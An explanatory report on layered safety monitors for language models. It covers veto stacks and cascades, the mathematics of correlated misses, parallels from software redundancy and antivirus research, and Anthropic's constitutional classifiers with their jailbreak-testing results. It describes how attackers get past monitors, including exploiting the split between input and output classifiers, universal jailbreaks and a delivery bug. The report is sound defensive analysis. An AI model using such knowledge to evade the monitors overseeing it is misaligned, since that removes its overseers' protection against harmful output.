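# The cost of layered output monitors for AI models and the correlation of their failures

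## How monitors are layered, and the arithmetic of two layers

Companies that offer a large language model to the public usually run other programs alongside it, many of them also language models, to check what users send and what the model returns. The generator is the model that writes the answers. A monitor is any component that scores the generator's inputs, outputs or actions and can flag them. A flag may lead to a refusal or only to a closer look.

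Companies also train generators to refuse harmful requests, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, says that current training methods are not robust enough on their own. Monitors also make mistakes, so developers use more than one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) notes that practitioners rarely state their reasoning, which is that one monitor may catch what another misses. How much protection this adds depends on how the developer connects the monitors and whether they miss the same cases.

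### The kinds of monitor

Some monitors are named for what they read. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer by itself. An exchange classifier reads the output together with the conversation that produced it, because an answer can look innocent on its own but harmful beside the question. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), built at the AI company Anthropic, first assesses the prompt alone and then checks the reply in batches of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) while the generator is still writing.

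Other names describe how the monitor works. A guard model is a separate language model that its developer has fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to mark prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a verdict. An activation probe is a classifier, much smaller than either, that reads the generator's activations, the numbers the generator computes internally on the way to its next word. Since the generator computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly one twenty-thousandth of the 8 billion or so used by a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Written rules need no training. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied a set of 174 text patterns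 that a program compares with each action an AI agent proposes to take.

The two ways of naming overlap, so that a guard model may well serve as an input classifier.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant with access to the company's computers to find out why a test server's disk is full and to free some space. An input classifier trained to spot requests about weapons reads the message and passes it. While the generator produces its reply, a probe scores its activations and an exchange classifier reads the text so far together with the request. Neither flags anything. The generator then proposes a command that deletes a folder of old logs. No pattern in the written rules matches the command. An LLM judge also reads it, and because the folder's name suggests that another team still uses it, the judge returns the verdict "review", which sends the command to a person.

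Five monitors handled that request, but only two of them, the rules and the judge, protected against a bad deletion. The others were there for a different danger, so it only makes sense to count layers for one kind of harm at a time. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make the same point with a simulated assistant whose numbers they chose for illustration. In their simulation, requests for documents that the user has no right to see pass every classifier, and only an access control on the documents stops them.

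### Veto stacks and escalation cascades

The word "layered" covers two arrangements with nearly opposite properties.

In a veto stack, any one layer can block, so harm passes only if every layer misses it. The argument for stacking layers is that their miss rates multiply if their errors are independent. In Yang's example, a rule layer misses 13.4% of the actions it should block and a judge misses 10.5%, so with independent errors the pair should miss about 1.4%. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same calculation to three layers. If the generator refuses an attack 60% of the time, an input classifier stops it 70% of the time and an output filter stops it 50% of the time, the attack gets through in 6% of attempts, down from 40% with the generator alone.

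Adding layers also blocks more harmless requests, because each request has to pass every layer and each layer makes its own mistakes. Two layers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag 1.99% if their mistakes are independent. In the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, two guardrails together block 4.9% of legitimate requests. The real rate can be much higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a false-refusal rate of 0.83 for a stack of seven safeguards, compared with the 0.60 they estimated from measuring each safeguard separately.

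In an escalation cascade, by contrast, a cheap layer screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive layer, which decides whether to block it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain that because the first layer doesn't block anything itself, it can flag a good deal of harmless traffic without annoying users, so a weaker and cheaper model is enough. But the cascade stops harm only if both layers catch it, so the second layer adds its own misses to those of the first. False alarms fall, because the cascade blocks a harmless request only if both layers flag it.

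The design is older than language models. Viola and Jones used it in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004) to examine an enormous number of small windows in a photograph, nearly all of which contain no face. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the cascade keeps about 90%. If each stage also lets through 30% of the non-faces that reach it, only about six in a million survive all ten. These products are exact even if the stages don't err independently, because Viola and Jones define each stage's rates on the examples that reach that stage. Rates measured separately on the full traffic can be multiplied like this only if the stages err independently. They are also likely to make the later stages look better than they are. Viola and Jones point out that the non-faces that get through the early stages are harder than typical ones, so later stages raise more false alarms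 at any given detection rate.

Deployed systems sometimes mix the two designs. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, let a probe clear exchanges it scores very low and flag those it scores very high, and use a language model only for the rest.

### When both layers miss

Let p1 and p2 be the miss rates of two layers, meaning the share of harmful cases that each lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that both let through as

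joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The miss correlation, φ (phi), is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, one column per layer, with a 1 for each case that layer missed. It is 0 when the misses are independent and positive when the layers tend to miss the same cases. The formula is an identity and involves no modelling. The probability that two events both happen equals the product of their probabilities plus their covariance, and for events that either happen or do not, multiplying the correlation by the square root gives the covariance.

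Suppose each layer misses 10%. The product is 1% and the square root is 0.09. With φ at 0, the pair misses 1%, a tenfold improvement on either layer alone. With φ at 0.4, the second term adds 3.6 percentage points and the pair misses 4.6%, only about a twofold improvement. Each layer then misses 46% of the cases the other misses, compared with 10% if their failures were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that a positive correlation shrinks the gain without removing it, as long as the added layer blocks something that the existing one lets through.

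φ can reach 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. If one layer misses 2% and the other 10%, φ cannot exceed about 0.43, even when the worse layer also misses everything the better one misses. A value of 0.4 would then mean almost total overlap, so Yang reports φ alongside the highest value each pair could attain. The formula also assumes that both layers judge the same input side by side. Some safeguards rewrite the prompt before the next one reads it, and in that case separately measured rates are not enough to determine how the combined layers will perform.

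Doctors have long faced this problem because they often order two tests for one disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) works through a stool test for bowel cancer that some patients took twice. If a doctor treats either positive result as a positive diagnosis, the two tests form a veto stack. One test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If the two tests failed independently, a repeat should have raised the detection rate from 90% to 99%. In this sample it stayed at 90%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first, while the share of healthy patients with a false alarm rose from 9.9% to 13.6%. With only ten cancers, the 90% is imprecise, and its confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

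### The same overlap in a cascade

Correlated misses hurt some arrangements but not others. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a modelling study prompted by COVID-19, states that when two tests are positively dependent, the second becomes more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. Dependence therefore weakens the second layer of a veto stack, which is needed for cases the first missed, and strengthens the second stage of a cascade, which is used only on cases the first caught.

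Recall is the share of harmful cases that a system catches. If the first stage of a cascade catches 95% and the second catches 90%, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, when the two are independent. If the first stage flags everything the second would catch, the cascade catches 90%. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel infection in French sheep, gives formulas for combining two tests when both must be positive and when one positive is enough. The same covariance term raises sensitivity, or recall, in the first case and lowers it in the second. The figures below are for two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases.

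| Miss correlation φ | Veto stack misses | Escalation cascade misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The cascade therefore catches at most as much harm as its weaker stage would alone. Adding a stage to a cascade saves money or removes false alarms, but it never catches more harm. A developer who wants to catch more must add a layer with a veto or improve an existing stage.

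Correlation has the opposite effect on harmless traffic, as Fanshawe and colleagues note for medical tests. A veto stack raises fewer false alarms in total when its layers wrongly flag the same harmless requests, while a cascade raises fewer when its stages wrongly flag different ones, since few requests then trip both. Ideally, the two stages of a cascade would flag the same harmful requests but different harmless ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report a result like this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study from Anthropic, where a weak first stage sometimes made the whole system slightly more accurate than the strong classifier alone. They think the two models' errors were uncorrelated, so the weak stage screened out many more would-be false alarms than true catches. They also warn that this result comes from a fixed test set. An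 attacker who can reliably get past the weak stage never has to face the strong one.

### What a cascade costs

Cascades are attractive mostly because they are cheap. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a monitor about as capable as the generator could double the cost of serving a request. A smaller monitor is cheaper, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet still adds about 25% to the cost.

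If c1 is the cost of running the cheap stage on one exchange, c2 the cost of the expensive stage, and e the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the cheap stage passes on, then the average cost per exchange is

c1 + e·c2

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues count only harmless examples in the escalation rate, because they assume that harmful ones make up a negligible part of real traffic. Viola and Jones treated faces the same way. On that assumption, the second stage's compute depends almost entirely on how many false alarms the first stage raises.

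In the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If c2 is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, a little under half the cost of sending everything to the second stage. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the paper reports. Halving the escalation rate would therefore reduce the total only to 0.38, whereas cutting the first stage's cost to a tenth would reduce it to 0.13. This explains the interest in probes, whose c1 is almost zero. Adding a first stage saves money only if it costs less than the second-stage work it avoids.

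A veto stack has no such saving and costs close to c1 + c2, because both layers read nearly everything. The second layer could skip whatever the first has blocked, but nearly all traffic is harmless and passes the first layer.

### Rare harm and many false alarms

The rarity of harm affects how likely a flag is to be correct even more than it affects the cost of a monitor. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others will catch 90 harmful exchanges and raise about 5,000 false flags, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct. A false-flag rate of 0.05% is already a demanding standard, since Anthropic's newest system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged that share of queries during a month of live traffic.

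Better recall would help little, since catching every attack would add only ten true flags. Axelsson (1999) reached the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. When intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate limits what the system can do, and it may have to fall to around 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the imagined monitor would raise 100 false flags and 90 true ones, few enough for a person to read them all. Kramár and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they choose thresholds, weighting the error rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

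If a second layer of equal quality also has a veto, and its errors are independent of the first layer's, it catches 9 of the 10 harmful exchanges the first layer missed and adds nearly 5,000 false flags. If φ is 0.4 on the harmful cases, it catches about 5 of the 10. As the second stage of a cascade, the new layer would read only the 5,090 exchanges already flagged. If it wrongly confirmed one in ten of the false flags, about 500 would remain, along with between 81 and 90 of the true ones. The better arrangement for a developer depends on how bad the missed exchanges are and on whether a false flag leads to a refused customer or takes up a minute of a reviewer's time.

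It also depends on φ, which can't be determined from a diagram of the system. Yang found both nearly independent and correlated failures in a single set of 560 agent actions that should have been blocked, counting a referral to a human as a catch. The rule layer and one judge together missed 1.3% of them, almost exactly what multiplication predicts. Two judges each missed 10.5%, so multiplication predicts that they would miss 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%, which puts φ at about 0.43 by the formula above. Layers might fail together because they come from the same model family or miss violations in the same language, as Darapaneni and colleagues suggest, or because some cases are hard for any monitor. The question for each deployed system and experiment is when the layers fail independently, as multiplication assumes.

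## The 1986 test of independently written programs

Decades before anyone added monitors to language models, software engineers faced the question of whether redundant programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The aim is to survive design mistakes, which identical backup copies would share. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978. The expense of writing several versions mostly limited the method to safety-critical systems until language models made extra versions cheap to write.

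The promised gain depended on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

### The experiment

Students in senior and graduate classes wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results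 with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

Knight and Leveson calculated how many joint failures to expect by chance if the programs failed independently. They used the 27 individual failure rates to find the probability that no program fails on a given input and the probability that exactly one does, then subtracted both from one to get the probability that two or more fail. The expected number was a little under 130 in the million inputs, about a tenth of the number observed. The difference was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

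Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Another pair from the two universities shared 15 failures, close to the 11 expected under independence.

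Some of the overlap came from programmers making the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

Redundancy still helped. A system of three voting programs fails when at least two of them fail, which happened on about 40 inputs in a million for the average trio. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about one system failure in a million inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

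Based on the published counts, an average pair of these programs arranged as a veto stack would fail on about 13 inputs in a million, 54 times less often than an average program alone. If their failures were independent, the pair would fail nearly 2,000 times less often. The observed rate corresponds to a φ of only about 0.02 in the joint miss formula. When each layer rarely fails, the product of the two miss rates is so small that even a tiny correlation can account for most joint failures.

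### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting the results.

The critics said that a casual classroom process had produced poor programs. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been harder. The critics also thought the six-page specification was too small to allow much diversity, and contrasted it with their own 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document specified the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ.

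The most serious objection was that researchers at UCLA had obtained a different result, finding only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting their programs. But they had counted matching faults, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that they had tested whether failures coincided. Programs can fail together without having matching faults. Many of the joint failures in the 1986 experiment came from faults that seemed unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence, which is stronger evidence than any of the arguments about method.

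All the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might produce different results, but noted that one student with more than ten years' professional experience shared failures with another who had none. They limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested. They said that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, but they did not claim that the method was useless.

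Joint failure is difficult to measure directly when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. For the same assurance about a stack of monitors, a developer would need the stack to catch every one of about 4,600 representative harmful cases. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the far lower failure rates that aircraft require.

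### Why varying difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs tend to fail together even if the programmers who wrote them had no contact. They imagined a population of programmers who could have been given the job, and defined θ(x) as the share of that population whose programs would fail on input x. Littlewood and colleagues call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

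Pick a program at random and then an input at random. The program fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty over all inputs. Now pick two programs separately. On any given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the choices were separate, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², so

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

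The first term is the answer that multiplication gives. The second is the difficulty effect, the joint failure that arises because some inputs are hard for everyone. It is a variance, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Multiplication therefore underestimates the joint failure of an average pair whenever difficulty varies.

The derivation doesn't rely on anything specific to programs, so it also applies to monitors drawn from a population of possible monitors. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy and a monitor misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it misses 55% of those. Overall, it misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%, or 10%. Two such monitors both miss 0.25% of the easy cases and 30.25% of the hard ones, which comes to 3.25% of all cases. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives only 1%. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the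 variance of θ, and φ is 0.25.

Within each class, the two monitors fail independently. Their failures are correlated when the classes are mixed, because a case that one monitor misses is more likely to be hard. Hard cases make up 10% of all cases but 55% of those the first monitor misses, which are the cases where the second monitor is needed.

Eckhardt and Lee also assume that the mix of inputs stays the same, but attackers have an incentive to change it. If half of the harmful cases in this example were hard, each monitor would miss 30% and the pair would miss about 15%, although neither monitor had changed.

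Low failure rates do not prevent the difficulty effect. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000, and nearly 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. If failures were independent, five programs voting together would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the difficulty effect it takes 17 programs.

### Deliberately different methods

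The result is less bleak if the two programs come from different populations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the same derivation gives

P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

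Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens here if the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. It can also be zero, for instance if B finds every input equally hard. Suppose harmful cases fall into two equal classes, and monitor A misses 18% of the first and 2% of the second, while monitor B does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss the same case only 0.36% of the time, less than the 1% expected from independence. Two monitors that both had A's profile would both miss 1.64% of cases.

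This gives a reason to combine monitors that work in different ways, and it may be why Yang's written rules and AI judge overlapped so much less than two AI judges did. But Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance for a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson data. They found a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Also, if method B misses far more than method A does, pairing A with B may let through more than pairing two versions of A.

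Engineers rarely know the difficulty functions of a new system, so for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components, safety engineers often use a single number called the beta factor. β is the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicate, as when a flood stops two pumps in the same room. If each component fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of roughly

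βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10%, the pair fails about once in 10,000 times, compared with once in a million if failures were independent. As p falls, the first term soon dominates, so a duplicate can't improve reliability by much more than a factor of 1/β, however good the components are. When failures are rare, β is nearly the same as φ. β is easy to use but leaves out a lot, and Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe failures whose probability changes from input to input.

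### Antivirus engines

Antivirus software gave researchers an early chance to measure how often security detectors miss the same threats, because many companies sell products that do the same job. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, used 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected in 2008. Every day for up to 30 days, they submitted each program to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many companies' engines. They dropped the six worst of the 32 engines, all six of which missed more than 10% of submissions, to avoid exaggerating the value of combining engines.

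None of the remaining 26 engines caught everything. When an alarm from any one engine counted as a detection, as in a veto stack, 80 of the 325 possible pairs and 52% of the trios missed nothing. These figures may slightly overstate the engines' performance, since VirusTotal shares submitted files with all the vendors, which helps them improve their engines during the 30 days.

The misses still overlapped. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), a fuller analysis of the same data, reports that pairs missed about a tenth as much as single engines on average. From the published ranges, the average engine missed at most 4.4% of submissions, so if misses were independent, pairs would have missed less than a twentieth as much. The paper also measured the difficulty of each malicious program as the share of checks it escaped. That share was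 below 1% for half of the programs but above 50% for the hardest. The best ten engines almost never missed the easiest three-quarters of the programs, but some programs still escaped at least half of those engines' checks.

*Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study with 922 malicious programs from August 2012 and found a smaller benefit. Among the 35 engines kept in the analysis, fewer than 12% of pairs and fewer than 24% of trios detected every program. In the earlier data, no program escaped more than 14 engines on the same day, so any 15 engines were enough to catch them all. In the new data, some programs escaped as many as 31 engines, so 32 were needed to be sure of catching them all.

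Requiring engines to agree before raising an alarm also reduces detection. In the 2008 data, only 4.6% of trios caught everything when two of the three engines had to flag a file, compared with 52% when one was enough. Fewer false alarms could justify that loss, but neither dataset contained any harmless files, so the researchers could not measure how many false alarms a vote would have prevented.

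## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published figures for four versions of a monitor it calls a constitutional classifier. The figures cover both harmless traffic and paid attackers, and the antivirus studies had data on neither. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) compared the four versions. The latest version costs far less than the first. It is less clear whether it is also harder to beat, because testers found only 21 serious failures across all four versions.

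The classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wanted to build a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

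### A written constitution and synthetic data

The constitution is a list, in plain English, of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. The version for chemical weapons lists acquiring restricted chemicals as content to block and high-school chemistry as content to allow. A language model without refusal training writes prompts and answers for each kind of content. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them as known types of jailbreak, so that the classifier learns from many versions of the same content. Finally, Anthropic fine-tunes a language model to act as the classifier, using all these examples and harmless conversations collected from contractors.

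Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new training data, but any gap in the constitution carries over to every classifier trained from it.

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score leads to a block. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms, measured on harmless traffic. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The limits applied to the whole system, so false alarms from both classifiers counted towards them. In a veto stack calibrated this way, a second layer doesn't push false alarms over the limit, but each layer may have to be less sensitive than it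 would be alone.

If a classifier gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and more attacks then score below it. This explains why training on examples generated from the list of permitted content improved robustness by more than 40%.

The first output classifier estimated, at each token the generator wrote, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer as soon as that estimate crossed the threshold. On about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the two classifiers together blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts the user had already received harmful content when the block came. These late blocks were about a third as common as attempts that the system never blocked, which made up 3.3%.

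### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and their best-known results come from different versions. Human attackers faced a prototype in which both classifiers were fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

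The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate too high for a commercial product. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that a bug-bounty programme against the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

In the original programme, researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the deployment software. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the software kept delivering it for a short time. A fault like this can defeat every layer at once, however different the layers are. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found more such bugs during later work and concluded that developers need to test the system end to end.

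The prototype also provides rare data on a veto stack as each layer is added. On a random sample of the attackers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16%, and a model trained to refuse gave one to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the other layers. The comparison does not include the output classifier without the input classifier, so it is unclear whether the output classifier stopped a smaller share of those attacks than it would have stopped of all attacks, and φ remains unknown.

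The attackers' reports show that the questions varied in difficulty. Only four reports contained at least half the detail for the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 did for the easiest. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that such variation is enough to make monitors' failures correlated.

Sharma and colleagues nonetheless assume independence when they estimate how much the safeguards reduce an attacker's chance of finishing a long project. In their model, the attacker must complete 50 steps and gets detailed help with 60% of them and partial help with the rest. Because the steps succeed or fail independently, a modest loss at each one multiplies into a roughly 100,000-fold reduction in the chance of finishing. They present the model as an illustration and list its simplifications. The independence assumption is the most worrying of these, since a universal jailbreak by definition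 succeeds on many questions.

Anthropic designed the second version to be practical. It fine-tuned smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave them a constitution that covered only chemical weapons, and tested them on automatically generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks from 86% to under 5%. They also raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by an estimated 23.7%.

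The input classifier accounted for about 97% of that added compute, because the two classifiers were the same size and inputs were much longer than outputs. In 1,000 sampled exchanges, the average input, including the earlier conversation and any documents, was about 19,300 tokens, and the average output was about 600.

The classifiers also block some users much more often than average. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the generator refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the added refusal rate on general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to small models' lack of scientific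 knowledge.

### From two classifiers to a probe

After further testing, Anthropic found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Such attacks often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues examined two of them, which cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap worried them because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

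In response, they replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, then added another in front of it that used less compute, and finally replaced that first-stage classifier with an activation probe. The table gives their results for all four systems. Relative compute is the compute used by the monitors alone, with the separate classifiers set at 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The intervals in the last column are exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts.

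| System | Relative compute | Production refusal rate | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attack queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
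| Probe, then probe-and-classifier ensemble | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate pair of classifiers because it ran a Haiku-sized model on the outputs, while the pair used a smaller one. The cascade then reduced the compute required, and its first stage accounted for 77% of what remained.

The same figures can be used to check the last row. If the second stage accounts for the other 23% of the 27.8 overhead while reading a tenth of the traffic, having it read all traffic would add about 64. The probe system also uses a second stage fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and sends it about 5.5% of traffic. Since 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, the second stage accounts for the entire reported overhead, and the probe adds no measurable overhead at the precision of these figures. Halving the escalation rate would halve the probe system's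 overhead, whereas it would have reduced the earlier cascade's by only about 12%.

Layering accounts for only part of the fall in cost from 150 to 3.5. By this reckoning, a newer base model and more efficient software first cut the cost from 150 to 64. (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues credit these changes with a threefold saving, which would make it 50.) The cascade then cut it to 27.8, and the probe cut it to 3.5.

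### Two different refusal rates

The 0.38% in the 2025 paper and the 0.073% in the table both describe systems with separate input and output classifiers, but the systems and measurements differ. Sharma and colleagues ran classifiers for chemical weapons on 5,000 sampled conversations and counted the additional refusals. The 0.38% amounts to 19 conversations, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.23% to 0.59%. The 0.073% is the share of queries that a later implementation refused in its first week of live use. That implementation covered all four types of weapon and had a stricter threshold, set to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat.

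A conversation usually contains several queries, so a rate per conversation tends to be higher than a rate per query. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because a rate of 0.073% would have produced about four refusals in the 2025 sample, but there were 19. The scope of the constitution doesn't explain it either, because wider coverage should produce more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four types of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

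The apparent progress depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic describes the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to 0.38%. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. The newest system also refuses more than the exchange classifier or the cascade did, about 39% more than the cascade.

The refusal rates in the table come from different traffic. Anthropic measured the probe system's rate in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the monitors scored live queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any. The other rates come from the first week after each system went live. People using different models in different months may well ask different things.

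### What 21 vulnerabilities can show

The intervals for the four vulnerability rates in the table overlap widely, although the rates fall from 18.7 to 5.1 per million queries and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the probe system as the most robust of the four. If the separate classifiers and the probe system were equally vulnerable per query, chance alone would put one or none of 14 vulnerabilities in the probe system about 15% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the cascade and the probe system is even weaker, because if their true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the probe system would occur about half the time.

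The evidence for exchange classifiers as a group is stronger. The three systems that use them had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million, compared with 18.7 for the separate pair. A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Reading both sides of the conversation plausibly helped, since the change addressed a known weakness, but the counts don't establish this at the usual 5% significance level. The counts are also not enough to rank the three newer systems.

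More testing could have settled the main comparison, between the probe system and the separate classifiers. If attackers had sent the probe system 695,000 queries, as many as the separate classifiers received, and found four or fewer serious vulnerabilities, the difference would have been significant at the 5% level. At the rate they actually found vulnerabilities, they would have found three or four in that many queries.

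These calculations understate the uncertainty because they treat each query as an independent attempt. Attackers build on their own earlier work, and one skilled person may find several related vulnerabilities. Anthropic also counted queries only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. The same filter would select a different set of users on a system with a different refusal rate.

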